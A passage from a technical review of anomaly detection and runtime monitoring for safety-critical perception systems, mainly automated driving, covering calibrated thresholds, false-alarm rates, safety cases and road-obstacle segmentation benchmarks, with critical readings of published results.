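The guaranteed false-alarm rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an engineer has only one. With 99 calibration inputs and $\alpha$ at 1%, about one engineer in seven would have a true false-alarm rate above 2%. With 999 inputs, fewer than one in 100 would. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but these may detect fewer anomalies.

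The assumption that future normal inputs resemble the calibration inputs is the hardest to satisfy. Thousands of video frames from one sunny drive meet the formula's sample-size requirement but are poor evidence of what the next drive will look like. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, faced a similar problem with pictures of airport runways. They put all pictures of the same runway in either the training data or the validation data, because such pictures are too alike to count as separate evidence. Frames from the same drive likewise need to be grouped together when building a calibration set for a car.

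Engineers who have examples of anomalies can choose the threshold that works best on them. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, point out that a high AUROC suggests a good threshold exists but doesn't ensure anyone can find it. They tuned thresholds for monitors that reject a classifier's mistakes, using data with and without the kind of threat that the test would contain. In 116 of 864 experiments, the threshold with the best F1 score made the monitor reject every test input. This can happen when most of the tuning inputs should be rejected. If 80% should be, rejecting everything gives a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. Dang and colleagues tried rebalancing the data and replacing F1 with a measure that also rewards accepting correct predictions.

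### When almost every alarm is false

A camera that records 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. A detector that flags 1% of normal frames therefore raises 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds.

Suppose that one frame in 10,000 is anomalous, and that the detector catches 95% of anomalous frames and flags 5% of normal ones. A million frames include 100 anomalous ones, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 normal frames. Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are real, which is 0.19%. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

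$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are anomalous, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the detector could flag only about one normal frame in 10,500.

If the scores of normal and anomalous frames are both Gaussian with the same spread, the detector in this example has an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, so the rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to it. A detector could still have an AUROC of 0.99 if it missed every anomaly at false-alarm rates below 1%, the only usable rates here.

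Measured results show the same problem at higher false-alarm rates. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) tested monitors built on the outputs of CIFAR-10 classifiers. One monitor detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.97 but flagged 10.4% of normal images when set to catch 95% of anomalies. At 10 frames a second, that is about 3,700 false alarms an hour. Two other combinations of classifier, monitor and anomalies had almost the same AUROC, 0.893 and 0.891, but flagged 31% and 48% of normal images.

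*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment that fixed the false-alarm rate at 5% instead. At that rate, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.87 detected 42% of anomalies. Another, with an AUROC of 0.86, detected none, probably because more than 5% of the normal images tied for the highest score.

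A detector that processes inputs in batches can limit the share of its alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values in a batch, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $kq/m$, and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. On average, at most a share $q$ of the flagged inputs are normal. The original proof assumed independent p-values, but conformal p-values depend on one another because they share a calibration set. Bates and colleagues prove that this bound on the average still holds, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also treats this dependence.

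The procedure needs many calibration inputs when anomalies are rare. To flag a single anomaly among 10,000 frames with $q$ at 10%, it needs a p-value of at most 0.00001. That requires at least 99,999 calibration inputs, and the anomaly must score higher than all of them.

### Combining evidence over time

Neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so false alarms tend to come in runs. An unusual road sign that stays in view for two seconds can cause 20 in succession. The 360 false alarms an hour would then come from 18 such signs, and a detector that waited for three in a row would still raise an alarm for every sign. If false alarms in different frames were independent, three in a row would occur only about once in 28 hours at a rate of 1% per frame.

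Using the same calibration set for every input also makes the p-values correlated, which can cause too many false alarms when they are combined. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, adds up $-2\ln p$ over all inputs in a batch and raises an alarm if the total is too high. Bates and colleagues show that if the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a false-alarm rate that should be 5% becomes 20.5%. The correlation between any two terms in the sum is only $1/(n+2)$, where $n$ is the size of the calibration set, but the effect adds up over a large batch.

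*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) accumulates evidence with a martingale, which is like the money of a gambler who bets that p-values will be small. The gambler starts with 1 and multiplies it by $\epsilon p^{\epsilon-1}$ after each p-value, where $\epsilon$ is between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.5 multiplies the money by 0.71, and one of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, so ten p-values of 0.01 in a row turn 1 into nearly 10 million. For normal inputs with independent, evenly spread p-values, the average multiplier is 1, and the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%.

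Their main detector uses a variational autoencoder:

1. For each frame, draw $N$ codes from the encoder's distribution and decode them.
2. Compute the squared error between the frame and each reconstruction, and convert each error into a p-value using the calibration images.
3. Combine the $N$ p-values, averaging over all values of $\epsilon$:

$$M_t = \int_0^1 \epsilon^N \,(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{\epsilon-1}\, d\epsilon$$

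4. Update a running total, $S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log M_{t-1} - \delta)$, and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

Subtracting $\delta$ makes the total drift back to zero during normal driving, so a brief disturbance is less likely to cause an alarm.

The test used a simulated emergency-braking system that estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images, 20 times a second. Training included only light rain. In 92 of 200 test runs the rain became heavier than in training, which could cause errors in the distance estimate. In one such run the estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

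Across the settings tested, the detector raised a false alarm in 0 to 2 of the 108 normal runs and missed none of the 92 anomalous ones. The average delay was 18 to 20 frames, or about 0.9 to 1 second, in which a car at 95 km/h travels about 25 metres. A second version replaced the autoencoder with a network that maps normal images close to a single point, and combined p-values from the last $N$ frames. Its delays were 12 to 21 frames, also with at most two false alarms.

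These results are less conclusive than they look. Cai and Koutsoukos describe a normal run that lasted 7 seconds. If the others were about as long, the 108 normal runs add up to about 13 minutes. Zero false alarms in that time is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 an hour. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose $\delta$ and $\tau$ by searching for settings with a short delay, apparently on the same runs.

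The martingale's guarantee doesn't carry over either. The $N$ reconstructions all come from one frame, so a normal frame that is hard to reconstruct makes all $N$ p-values small at once, as happened with a speed-limit sign. In the second version, the p-values come from overlapping moments of the same drive, and Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that these p-values may not be independent. Their p-value also leaves out the +1, so a frame that scores above every calibration image gets a p-value of 0 and an infinite martingale unless the software sets a floor.

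A larger $N$ also takes longer. Ten reconstructions took 37 milliseconds, but 20 took 75, which is more than the 50 milliseconds between frames. The second version took only about 2 milliseconds.

### Harmless changes that raise the score

A benign shift is a harmless change in the inputs, such as new lighting, that the detector was not trained on. It breaks the assumption behind the p-value, so the guaranteed false-alarm rate no longer holds. A condition that is rare in the normal data can also cause excess false alarms if it later becomes more common. Suppose 1% of calibration frames come from night drives, and these frames all have the highest scores. A threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate can then flag every night frame and still meet that rate. If the car later drives at night half the time, about half of all frames will cause false alarms.

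Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Mismatch*, measured this effect in recordings of factory machines, where the task is to detect faults by sound. Most training recordings came from common working conditions and a few from rare ones. They trained a flow-matching model on 128 features per recording and scored each recording by its velocity gap, as in Chen's Flow Mismatching. Normal recordings from the rare conditions scored clearly higher than those from the common ones, because the model had learned the rare conditions less well.

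Their correction finds the training recording $y'$ whose features are closest to those of the test recording $y$, and subtracts its score:

$$S(y) = R(y) - R(y')$$

$R$ is the velocity gap averaged over 40 noise vectors and four time points, with the same noise for both recordings. A healthy machine in a rare condition might score 1.4 and a faulty one in a common condition 1.3, so any threshold that flags the faulty machine also flags the healthy one. If their nearest training recordings score 1.35 and 1.0, subtracting these gives corrected scores of 0.05 and 0.3, and the faulty machine now scores higher.

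The correction narrowed the gap between conditions and improved results on all five yearly datasets that contain such a shift. But the gains were small, with the average challenge score over six datasets rising from 70.53 to 71.01. Switching from sound spectrograms to learned features had already raised it from 59.35 to 70.53. A detector based on distances to the nearest training recordings averaged 70.79 and scored slightly higher on the three most recent datasets.

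Subtracting a neighbour's score requires a neighbour from the same condition. If the training data contain no recordings from a condition, the nearest one comes from a different condition, and its score may be a poor guide to how high a healthy machine should score. An engineer then has to collect normal data from the new condition or accept more false alarms.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

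A runtime monitor scores inputs during operation and can trigger a fallback. It is usually meant to prevent harm from a perception system's mistakes, but an unusual input is only an indirect sign of a mistake. The system may handle a foggy image correctly and misread a clear one.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured the overlap between anomalies and classifier errors by simulating a perfect anomaly detector, which rejects every anomaly and accepts every normal input. They paired two image classifiers with 27 sets of anomalies, which contained unfamiliar classes, altered images or deliberate attacks. When the anomalies were unfamiliar classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests, because those errors occurred on normal images. It missed more with the altered images and attacks, and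 also rejected many images that the classifier got right. For example, one classifier was 93.7% accurate on ordinary images and 80.4% accurate when the images were moderately brightened. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every error it caught.

Anomalies are also much rarer in operation than in such tests. If a classifier is 94% accurate on normal inputs and one input in 10,000 is anomalous, a million inputs produce about 60,000 errors on normal inputs and at most 100 on anomalies. A perfect anomaly detector would catch less than 0.2% of the classifier's errors. It may still be worth having, because testing before release is less likely to reveal errors on anomalies than errors on normal inputs.

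Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch. Six monitors compared differently by that standard than by their ability to detect anomalies. They also suggest fitting a monitor without the misclassified training images. For one simple monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and left precision at 68%.

Dario and colleagues applied this standard to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the limits the system was designed for. The second is an anomaly detector that flags images with unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges. The third checks whether the network's internal features fall within the range seen for correct detections. The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images.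 All columns in the table except the last give percentages of all images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight limits | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image anomalies | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Network features | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Rejecting images at random would give about 20% in the last column, so the anomaly detector was hardly better than chance at finding the network's errors. The monitor of network features caught nearly as many errors with less than half as many needless rejections.

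The ranking changed when Dario and colleagues degraded the images. In the heaviest fog, the anomaly detector missed errors on only 1.2% of images, while the monitor of network features missed them on 21.3%. But the network was still right on 71% of the foggy images, and the anomaly detector rejected nearly all of those too (67% of all foggy images). With the strongest random noise, the detector rejected every image, which was reasonable because the network was wrong on 82% of them.

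This anomaly detector is deliberately simple, and a better one might separate clear images more usefully. But detecting fog more accurately would not solve the fog problem, because a perfect anomaly detector would reject every foggy image. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too many correct outputs to be used in safety-critical systems.

### What a safety case needs from a monitor

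A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. For road vehicles, the older standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a working camera system that fails to detect a pedestrian.

ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. Developers look for unknown unsafe situations through analysis and testing, and then change the system to make the known ones safe. They repeat this until the remaining risk is acceptable. Since developers can't find every unsafe situation in advance, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) argue that the process should lead to a requirement for a monitor. ISO/PAS 8800, which deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles,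 was still in preparation when Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) mentioned it in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*.

The standard lets developers decide what evidence is sufficient, so they have to define measurable requirements themselves. Henriksson and colleagues give an example for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. A monitor rejects pixels with unusual outputs. The remaining pixels must cover at least half of the image and have a risk of at most 15%, where risk measures how poorly the predicted and true regions overlap. Three networks trained on the German street scenes of Cityscapes met both requirements on new Cityscapes images, but none met them on BDD100K, which has scenes from the United States and Israel. At half coverage, the best network's risk on BDD100K was 28.6%. These results are optimistic because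 the test varied the threshold separately for each image.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, publish a complete safety case for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. It has to detect pedestrians on an otherwise empty country road in clear daylight. Its pedestrian-recognition component, which includes an autoencoder as the monitor, must meet these limits among others:

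- It may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It may produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image.
- It must process at least 10 images a second.

If the component ran continuously, a rate of one false detection per 1,000 images would produce 36 an hour. SMIRK avoids much of this problem by using the camera only when its radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision. The autoencoder then checks only images in which the system has already detected a pedestrian. Real emergencies are far more common among these images than among all images, so a larger share of alarms can be real.

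The four-second limit also restricts how long a monitor can gather evidence. A one-second delay, as in Cai and Koutsoukos's tests, would use a quarter of the time available.

A safety case must also define what happens after an alarm. Henriksson and colleagues note that rejecting a prediction doesn't remove the risk, and that the vehicle should proceed with caution. In SMIRK, an alarm from the autoencoder prevents automatic braking. This guards against needless sudden braking, which Borg and colleagues say a driver has no chance to counteract. They rate a missed pedestrian as easier to control, since the driver can still brake, but conclude that the system must reduce both hazards.

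This fallback makes the monitor's false alarms dangerous, because an alarm about a real pedestrian switches off the protection. SMIRK also permanently treats an object as anomalous once the autoencoder rejects it in a single image. If the autoencoder wrongly rejected 1% of images independently, a pedestrian in view for four seconds at 10 images a second would have a 33% chance of being ignored. Correlation between neighbouring images would lower that figure. Borg and colleagues set the threshold at a mean squared error of 0.004, which rejects about as many validation images as there were anomalies among them. Those anomalies were plain geometric shapes, so the threshold has little relevance to what a camera would record on a real road. The researchers also had to switch the autoencoder off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were highly unreliable.

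## Detecting unknown objects and scenes in driving

An image from a car's camera can be unfamiliar because the whole scene differs from the training data, as in thick fog or a new kind of street, or because an ordinary scene contains an unknown object, such as a mattress on a motorway. A detector can flag an unfamiliar scene with one score per image, but it needs a score for every pixel to locate an object.

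### Scoring the whole scene

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, trained a variational autoencoder (VAE) on roughly 8,000 simulated images of a motorway in sunshine. They used the negative of the VAE's bound on the log-likelihood as the anomaly score. One set of anomalies was the motorway test images with fog added, and the other was 488 images of city streets. The AUROC was 1 for both sets.

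The fog test is easy because each foggy image is a sunny one with fog added, which changes most of the picture. The normal test images also show the same kind of simulated road as the training images, so they should score low. Real driving would add borderline cases such as thin mist, and harmless changes in light that also raise the score. City streets scored closer to the normal images than fog did, but the AUROC was 1 for both, so it doesn't show this difference. Henriksson and colleagues also defined tests on real video, with night and rain as the anomalies, but ran the autoencoder only on the simulated images.

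It is harder to tell whether the score can warn of a crash. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* with a monitor called SelfOracle. It reconstructs each camera frame and averages the error over recent frames, so that one odd frame doesn't trigger an alarm. To choose a threshold, they fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. For one VAE, the fitted curve has a mean of about 0.038, and a false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at about 0.065.

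Three published steering networks drove 72 simulations on three tracks, some in normal conditions and others with intermittent darkness, rain, snow or fog. An alarm counted as a success only if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. Stocco and colleagues report that SelfOracle predicted 77% of these failures, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. At three seconds per window, that is about 12 false alarms an hour.

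The detailed results for DAVE-2, a steering network from Nvidia, are less favourable. With a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the VAE caught 149 of 196 failures (76%) and raised alarms in 4.2% of normal windows. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 0.3% but caught only 55% of failures. At the looser threshold, a convolutional autoencoder caught just 6 of the 196 failures.

In the simulations with darkness or bad weather, 304 of the VAE's 453 alarms at the looser threshold were not followed by a failure. Many of these alarms may have correctly identified unusual conditions that the car handled anyway. SelfOracle can't distinguish these conditions from ones that cause failures because it uses no information from the steering network. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls this the main criticism of the method,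 whose only link to the steering network is that both learned from the same images.

#### GANomaly on real streets

*Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes* tested GANomaly on photographs from the Berkeley DeepDrive collection. GANomaly compares the code of an image with the code of its reconstruction. The training set had 6,239 images without riders, bicycles, motorcycles or trains. The test set had 902 more such images and 957 that contained at least one of the four.

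GANomaly's usual score did no better than chance. A variant that used the same encoder for the input image and its reconstruction flagged 3 of the 957 anomalous images and 16 of the 902 normal ones. The decoder had learned to reconstruct a motorcycle as accurately as the rest of the street. The labels were also poor for this purpose, since some images labelled as containing a train showed no visible train.

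The paper also reports an accuracy of 96.3%, but this figure does not measure how well the method detects anomalies, because the researchers rescaled the scores of the normal and anomalous images separately. Doing that requires already knowing which images are anomalous.

Even if the decoder had reconstructed motorcycles poorly, the average error over the image might not have revealed them. If a motorcycle covers 1% of an image and has five times the usual reconstruction error, the average rises by only 4%. In the distribution fitted for SelfOracle, the errors of normal frames have a standard deviation of about 26% of their mean, so a 4% rise would go unnoticed. Finding objects therefore requires a score for each part of the image.

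### Regenerating the scene from its labels

Most methods for finding unknown objects start with a semantic segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a known class such as road, car or person. The street scenes of Cityscapes have 19 such classes. A network trained on them has no label for a mattress, so it gives the mattress a wrong one. Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, turn this mistake into an anomaly score:

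1. Segment the photograph to get a map of labels.
2. Give the map, without the photograph, to a conditional GAN, whose generator produces an image to match a given input. Here it draws a street scene that fits the labels.
3. Compare the photograph with the generated scene, using a third network that also sees the labels and outputs a score for each pixel.

If the segmentation network labels a box as road, the generator draws asphalt where the box was. It cannot copy the box's appearance because its input, the label map, contains no colours or textures. An autoencoder might have copied the box, because it encodes the box's own pixels.

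The third network, called the discrepancy network, learns which differences between the photograph and the generated image matter. Subtracting one image from the other would not work, because the generator may produce a red car where the photograph has a blue one. Lis and colleagues trained the discrepancy network without any unknown objects. They took correctly labelled street scenes, changed the labels of some objects to random other classes, generated images from the altered label maps, and trained the network to find the altered objects.

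The method was tested on Lost and Found, a collection of photographs of small items, such as toys and cargo, left on the road, and on 60 internet photographs of animals, rocks and lost tyres. It had a higher AUROC than two measures of the segmentation network's uncertainty and than an autoencoder trained on patches of road. The uncertainty measures often highlighted irrelevant parts of the background.

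The method fails when the wrong label is nearly right. In one photograph, the segmentation network labelled animals as people, and the discrepancy network did not flag the animals. Lis and colleagues point out that the car would still detect that something was there. The method also gives high scores to some correctly labelled regions, such as an unusual fence or a dark sky. They acknowledge that such false alarms would be distracting in a real car.

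Removing the object's appearance before redrawing the scene seems essential. In *Experiments on Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving by Forward-Backward Style Transfers*, Bogdoll, Zhang and colleagues (2022) turned street photographs into paintings in the style of Van Gogh and other artists, then back into photographs. They hoped that unknown objects would disappear or become distorted, but the objects remained clearly visible, and the paper reports a negative result. Style transfer is designed to preserve the content of a picture, so it preserves the unknown object too.

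#### SynBoost and JSR-Net

SynBoost (2021) adds the segmentation network's uncertainty to image resynthesis. According to *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022), its comparison network receives the photograph, the labels, the generated image, a map of perceptual differences and two maps of uncertainty. One uncertainty map shows the entropy of the class probabilities at each pixel, and the other shows a distance computed from those probabilities. An object that the generator redraws well can still be detected if the segmentation network's predictions for it were uncertain.

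JSR-Net (2021) reconstructs only the road, using the segmentation network's internal features. Training lowers the reconstruction error on road pixels and raises it everywhere else. A second module combines this error with the segmentation output, and is trained on images with patches of noise or pieces of other scenery on the road.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark for this task, also describes a method that erases one patch of road at a time and fills the gap from its surroundings. A discrepancy network then compares the filled-in image with the original. The method requires the road's location in advance, which limits it to obstacles on the road surface.

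### Using the generative model only in training

Generating an image for every frame takes time. NFlowJS (2021) avoids this by using its normalizing flow only during training. The flow generates small patches, which are pasted into normal street scenes, and the segmentation network learns to give all classes equal probability in those patches. The flow is trained both to generate patches that lead to such predictions and to give real patches a high likelihood. Together, these aims move its samples towards the edge of the normal data, much as in the GAN of Lee and colleagues.

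Some generated patches contain parts that look just like normal scenery, and punishing confidence there too harshly would damage ordinary segmentation. NFlowJS therefore uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted class probabilities $P$ and equal probabilities $U$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(U,P) = \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(U+P)$$

Suppose the network's confidence in one of 19 classes rises from 99% to 99.99%, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other classes. The penalty Lee and colleagues use, $\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P)$, doubles from 4.2 to 8.5, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises only from 0.56 to 0.59. Very confident predictions therefore can't dominate training when the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the penalty.

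In operation, NFlowJS needs only the segmentation network and a score computed from its output. It processes 18.4 frames a second, according to Bogdoll and colleagues, who in 2022 considered it the best camera-based method. They judged SynBoost too slow to use while driving. The original work on image resynthesis and JSR-Net gave no speeds.

DenseHybrid (2022) applies a density model to features that the segmentation network has already computed. Its anomaly score combines the likelihood of those features with the classifier's confidence. It also trains on negative examples, made by cutting objects from other image collections and pasting them into street scenes. DOOD (2024) uses a diffusion model to compute an anomaly score for each pixel.

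### Results on road benchmarks

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) compares SynBoost and DenseHybrid with newer methods. The Fishyscapes benchmark, first published in 2019, includes a set of Lost and Found photographs. SegmentMeIfYouCan has one track for anomalies of all kinds and another for small obstacles on the road. RoadAnomaly is the collection of 60 photographs from Lis and colleagues.

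Each cell gives the average precision, followed by FPR95, both computed over pixels.

| Method | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies | SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynBoost (2021) | 0.61, 31% | 0.69, 31% | 0.81, 2.8% | 0.42, 60% |
| DenseHybrid (2022) | 0.70, 5.1% | 0.61, 53% | 0.89, 0.7% | 0.64, 43% |
| RPL+CoroCL (2023) | 0.71, 2.5% | 0.89, 7.2% | 0.97, 0.1% | 0.72, 18% |
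| RbA with pasted objects (2023) | 0.71, 6.3% | – | – | 0.85, 6.9% |
| Maskomaly (2023) | 0.17, 36% | 0.94, 2.8% | 0.88, 2.8% | 0.73, 29% |
| Yan and Elger (2026) | 0.75, 11% | 0.93, 2.9% | 0.93, 0.4% | 0.76, 29% |

The best average precision in every column comes from one of the bottom four methods, none of which generates images or fits a density to normal data. RPL+CoroCL adds a small network that learns from pasted objects how anomalies alter the features. RbA gives a high score to pixels that fit none of the known classes. Maskomaly uses a segmentation network that outputs a set of candidate masks, and identifies anomalies from those masks without further training.

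Yan and Elger build on Maskomaly by looking for gaps in the area labelled as road. They crop each gap and pass it to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, along with descriptions of the 19 known classes. If no description fits with a confidence above 0.8, they treat the gap as an anomaly. Adding a few general descriptions, such as an unexpected object on the road, raised average precision on Lost and Found from 0.67 to 0.75.

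These results come from small validation sets, with 10 images for the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies, 30 for its obstacles and 100 for Lost and Found. Yan and Elger reran only Maskomaly, so the other figures come from work that used different segmentation networks. The comparison also leaves out JSR-Net, NFlowJS and DOOD. It is reasonable evidence that the older generative methods no longer perform best, but it only weakly supports any ranking of the newer ones.

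A low FPR95 can still mean many false detections. A Lost and Found photograph has about 2.1 million pixels, so DenseHybrid's 5.1% amounts to roughly 100,000 falsely flagged pixels per image. A car would need to group pixels into objects and discard most of the groups before acting on the rest.

### Industrial detectors on a simulated road

*AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors, designed mainly for factory inspection, on AnoVox, a driving dataset made with the CARLA simulator. The test used 1,850 frames from ten scenes, and about 15% of the frames contained an unexpected object at a critical point on the road. All the detectors work on pretrained features, and only FastFlow and PaDiM model a density. The test included no GAN, diffusion model or pixel autoencoder.

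The table gives results with DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, as the pretrained network. The times are for an ordinary Intel i5 processor.

| Detector | Approach | AUROC for frames | Average precision for pixels | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastFlow | Normalizing flow | 1.00 | 0.39 | 28 ms |
| PaDiM | Gaussian at each position | 0.99 | 0.46 | 1,200 ms |
| PatchCore | Feature memory | 0.99 | 0.02 | 35 ms |
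| CFA | Adapted feature memory | 0.72 | 0.47 | 32 ms |
| STFPM | Imitation of a pretrained network | 0.93 | 0.42 | 35 ms |
| RD4AD | Feature reconstruction | 0.94 | 0.17 | 103 ms |
| Dinomaly | Feature reconstruction | 1.00 | 0.66 | 45 ms |
| SuperSimpleNet | Training on synthetic anomalies | 0.58 | 0.01 | 32 ms |

FastFlow was best at recognising frames that contained an anomaly, with an F1 score of 0.97, though this used the threshold that worked best on the test images. Dinomaly was much better at locating the object. A version of Dinomaly with a smaller pretrained network located objects equally well in 19 milliseconds and needed only 38 megabytes of memory. PaDiM took 45 milliseconds with the compact MobileNet as its pretrained network and 24 seconds with WideResNet.

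Oddly, PatchCore recognised nearly all the anomalous frames but hardly ever gave its highest scores to the anomalous object. Genilotti and colleagues attribute this to its memory, which ignores where in the image a patch lies. That explains the poor localisation but not the near-perfect recognition. PatchCore may have picked up some other difference between the normal and anomalous frames, in which case its AUROC of 0.99 would not hold on real roads.

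Dinomaly had two recurring failures. It missed objects that covered very few pixels, which Genilotti and colleagues attribute to coarse patch features, and it sometimes marked the wrong area where the road curved.

### A trial with a real car

In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) tested a runtime monitor in a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park in Germany. An actor lay on the ground in the car's path. The training data had no one in that position, so the monitor flagged the actor as an anomaly and the car made an emergency stop. After retraining on the recorded images, the perception system recognised the actor as a pedestrian, and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

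In a second scene, a box with a poster of a car on it stood in the way. The camera system classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar system, which measures distances with laser light, found no vehicle. A separate monitor detected the disagreement and stopped the car. It compares the outputs of perception systems and does not use an anomaly score.

Aslam and colleagues describe their evaluation as qualitative and report no detection rate, false-alarm rate or reaction time. They did not test the planned switch to a simpler perception system without machine learning. The second run with the actor repeated a scene that had just been added to the training data, so it doesn't show that the system can recognise other people lying in other roads. Aslam and colleagues name autoencoders and GANomaly as methods for the monitor but don't specify which one ran in the car. They cite the DeepDrive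 study for GANomaly, although GANomaly failed in that study.

### Asking a vision-language model

An anomaly score can't distinguish a dangerous object from a harmless one. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, might, because it has learned about many more things than appear in the driving data. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) tested Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1-7B as a monitor that runs alongside the driving system. The model received five frames from every five seconds of video and had to answer "Normal" or "Anomaly".

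On clips made for practising the British driving theory test, the model detected 51 of 66 hazards, or 77%. It also raised false alarms in 84 of 180 normal windows, so only 38% of its alarms were correct. Each check took about half a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, which is far slower than the feature detectors but may be fast enough for hazards that develop over several seconds. Compressing the model's weights to 4 bits shortened each check by only a tenth and reduced the share of hazards detected to 11%.

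Runwal and colleagues set targets of at least 80% precision and 90% recall. They consider the precision target met because the model reached 83% in a separate test on still photographs of roads. But 79% of those photographs showed damage, so flagging every image would have given a precision of 79%. The model also missed more than half of the damaged roads. Runwal and colleagues conclude that the model must not be the only safety layer until its recall improves.

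### Small objects and few rare events

Distance makes the object task much harder than average scores suggest. At 100 km/h, a car that takes one second to react and then brakes hard needs about 83 metres to stop. With a typical camera that covers 50 degrees in 2,048 pixels, a box 30 cm wide spans about 66 pixels at 10 metres but only 8 at 83 metres. Halving the resolution, as Lis and colleagues did to save memory, leaves only 4 pixels at that distance. The nearby box covers about 70 times as many pixels as the distant one, so it counts about 70 times as much in a pixel-level score, even though the car is too close to avoid it by braking.

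How researchers obtain anomalies also affects the results. One part of Fishyscapes uses objects pasted into Cityscapes photographs, and a detector may respond to traces of the pasting. Collecting normal and anomalous images separately creates a similar problem. Runwal and colleagues trained a conventional detector to distinguish intact roads from damaged ones and got an AUROC of nearly 1, but the images of intact and damaged roads came from different collections. They concluded that the detector had mostly learned to tell the collections apart.

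Genilotti and colleagues point out that both SegmentMeIfYouCan datasets contain only images with anomalies. Researchers can use such datasets to measure false detections in the rest of each image, but not how often a detector would raise an alarm on an uneventful drive. AnoVox includes normal frames, but 1,850 frames at 10 a second would last only about three minutes.

Showing that a detector catches rare events takes far more driving. To be 95% confident that it misses at most 10% of some kind of hazard, it would have to catch 29 independent examples without a miss. If that hazard occurred once every 100,000 kilometres, collecting them would take about 2.9 million kilometres. Aslam and colleagues cite an estimate of 6.62 billion kilometres for validating a motorway driving system as a whole. Simulation and staged scenes can supply examples much faster, but only of hazards that someone has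 already thought of.

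## Contaminated training data and deliberate manipulation

The detectors described so far learn from data that supposedly contain no anomalies, but a few often slip into the training set. Their tests also mostly use anomalies that nobody designed to escape detection, while smugglers and network intruders have good reason to make their activity look normal.

### Anomalies in the training set

Bouman and Heskes cite several studies in which autoencoders easily learned to reconstruct anomalies in their training data. Even a small share of anomalies can matter because the loss squares the errors. Suppose 5% of the training images are anomalies and, early in training, their squared errors are 20 times those of normal images. The anomalies then account for slightly more than half of the total loss, so learning to reconstruct them can reduce the loss about as much as learning to reconstruct all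 the normal images.

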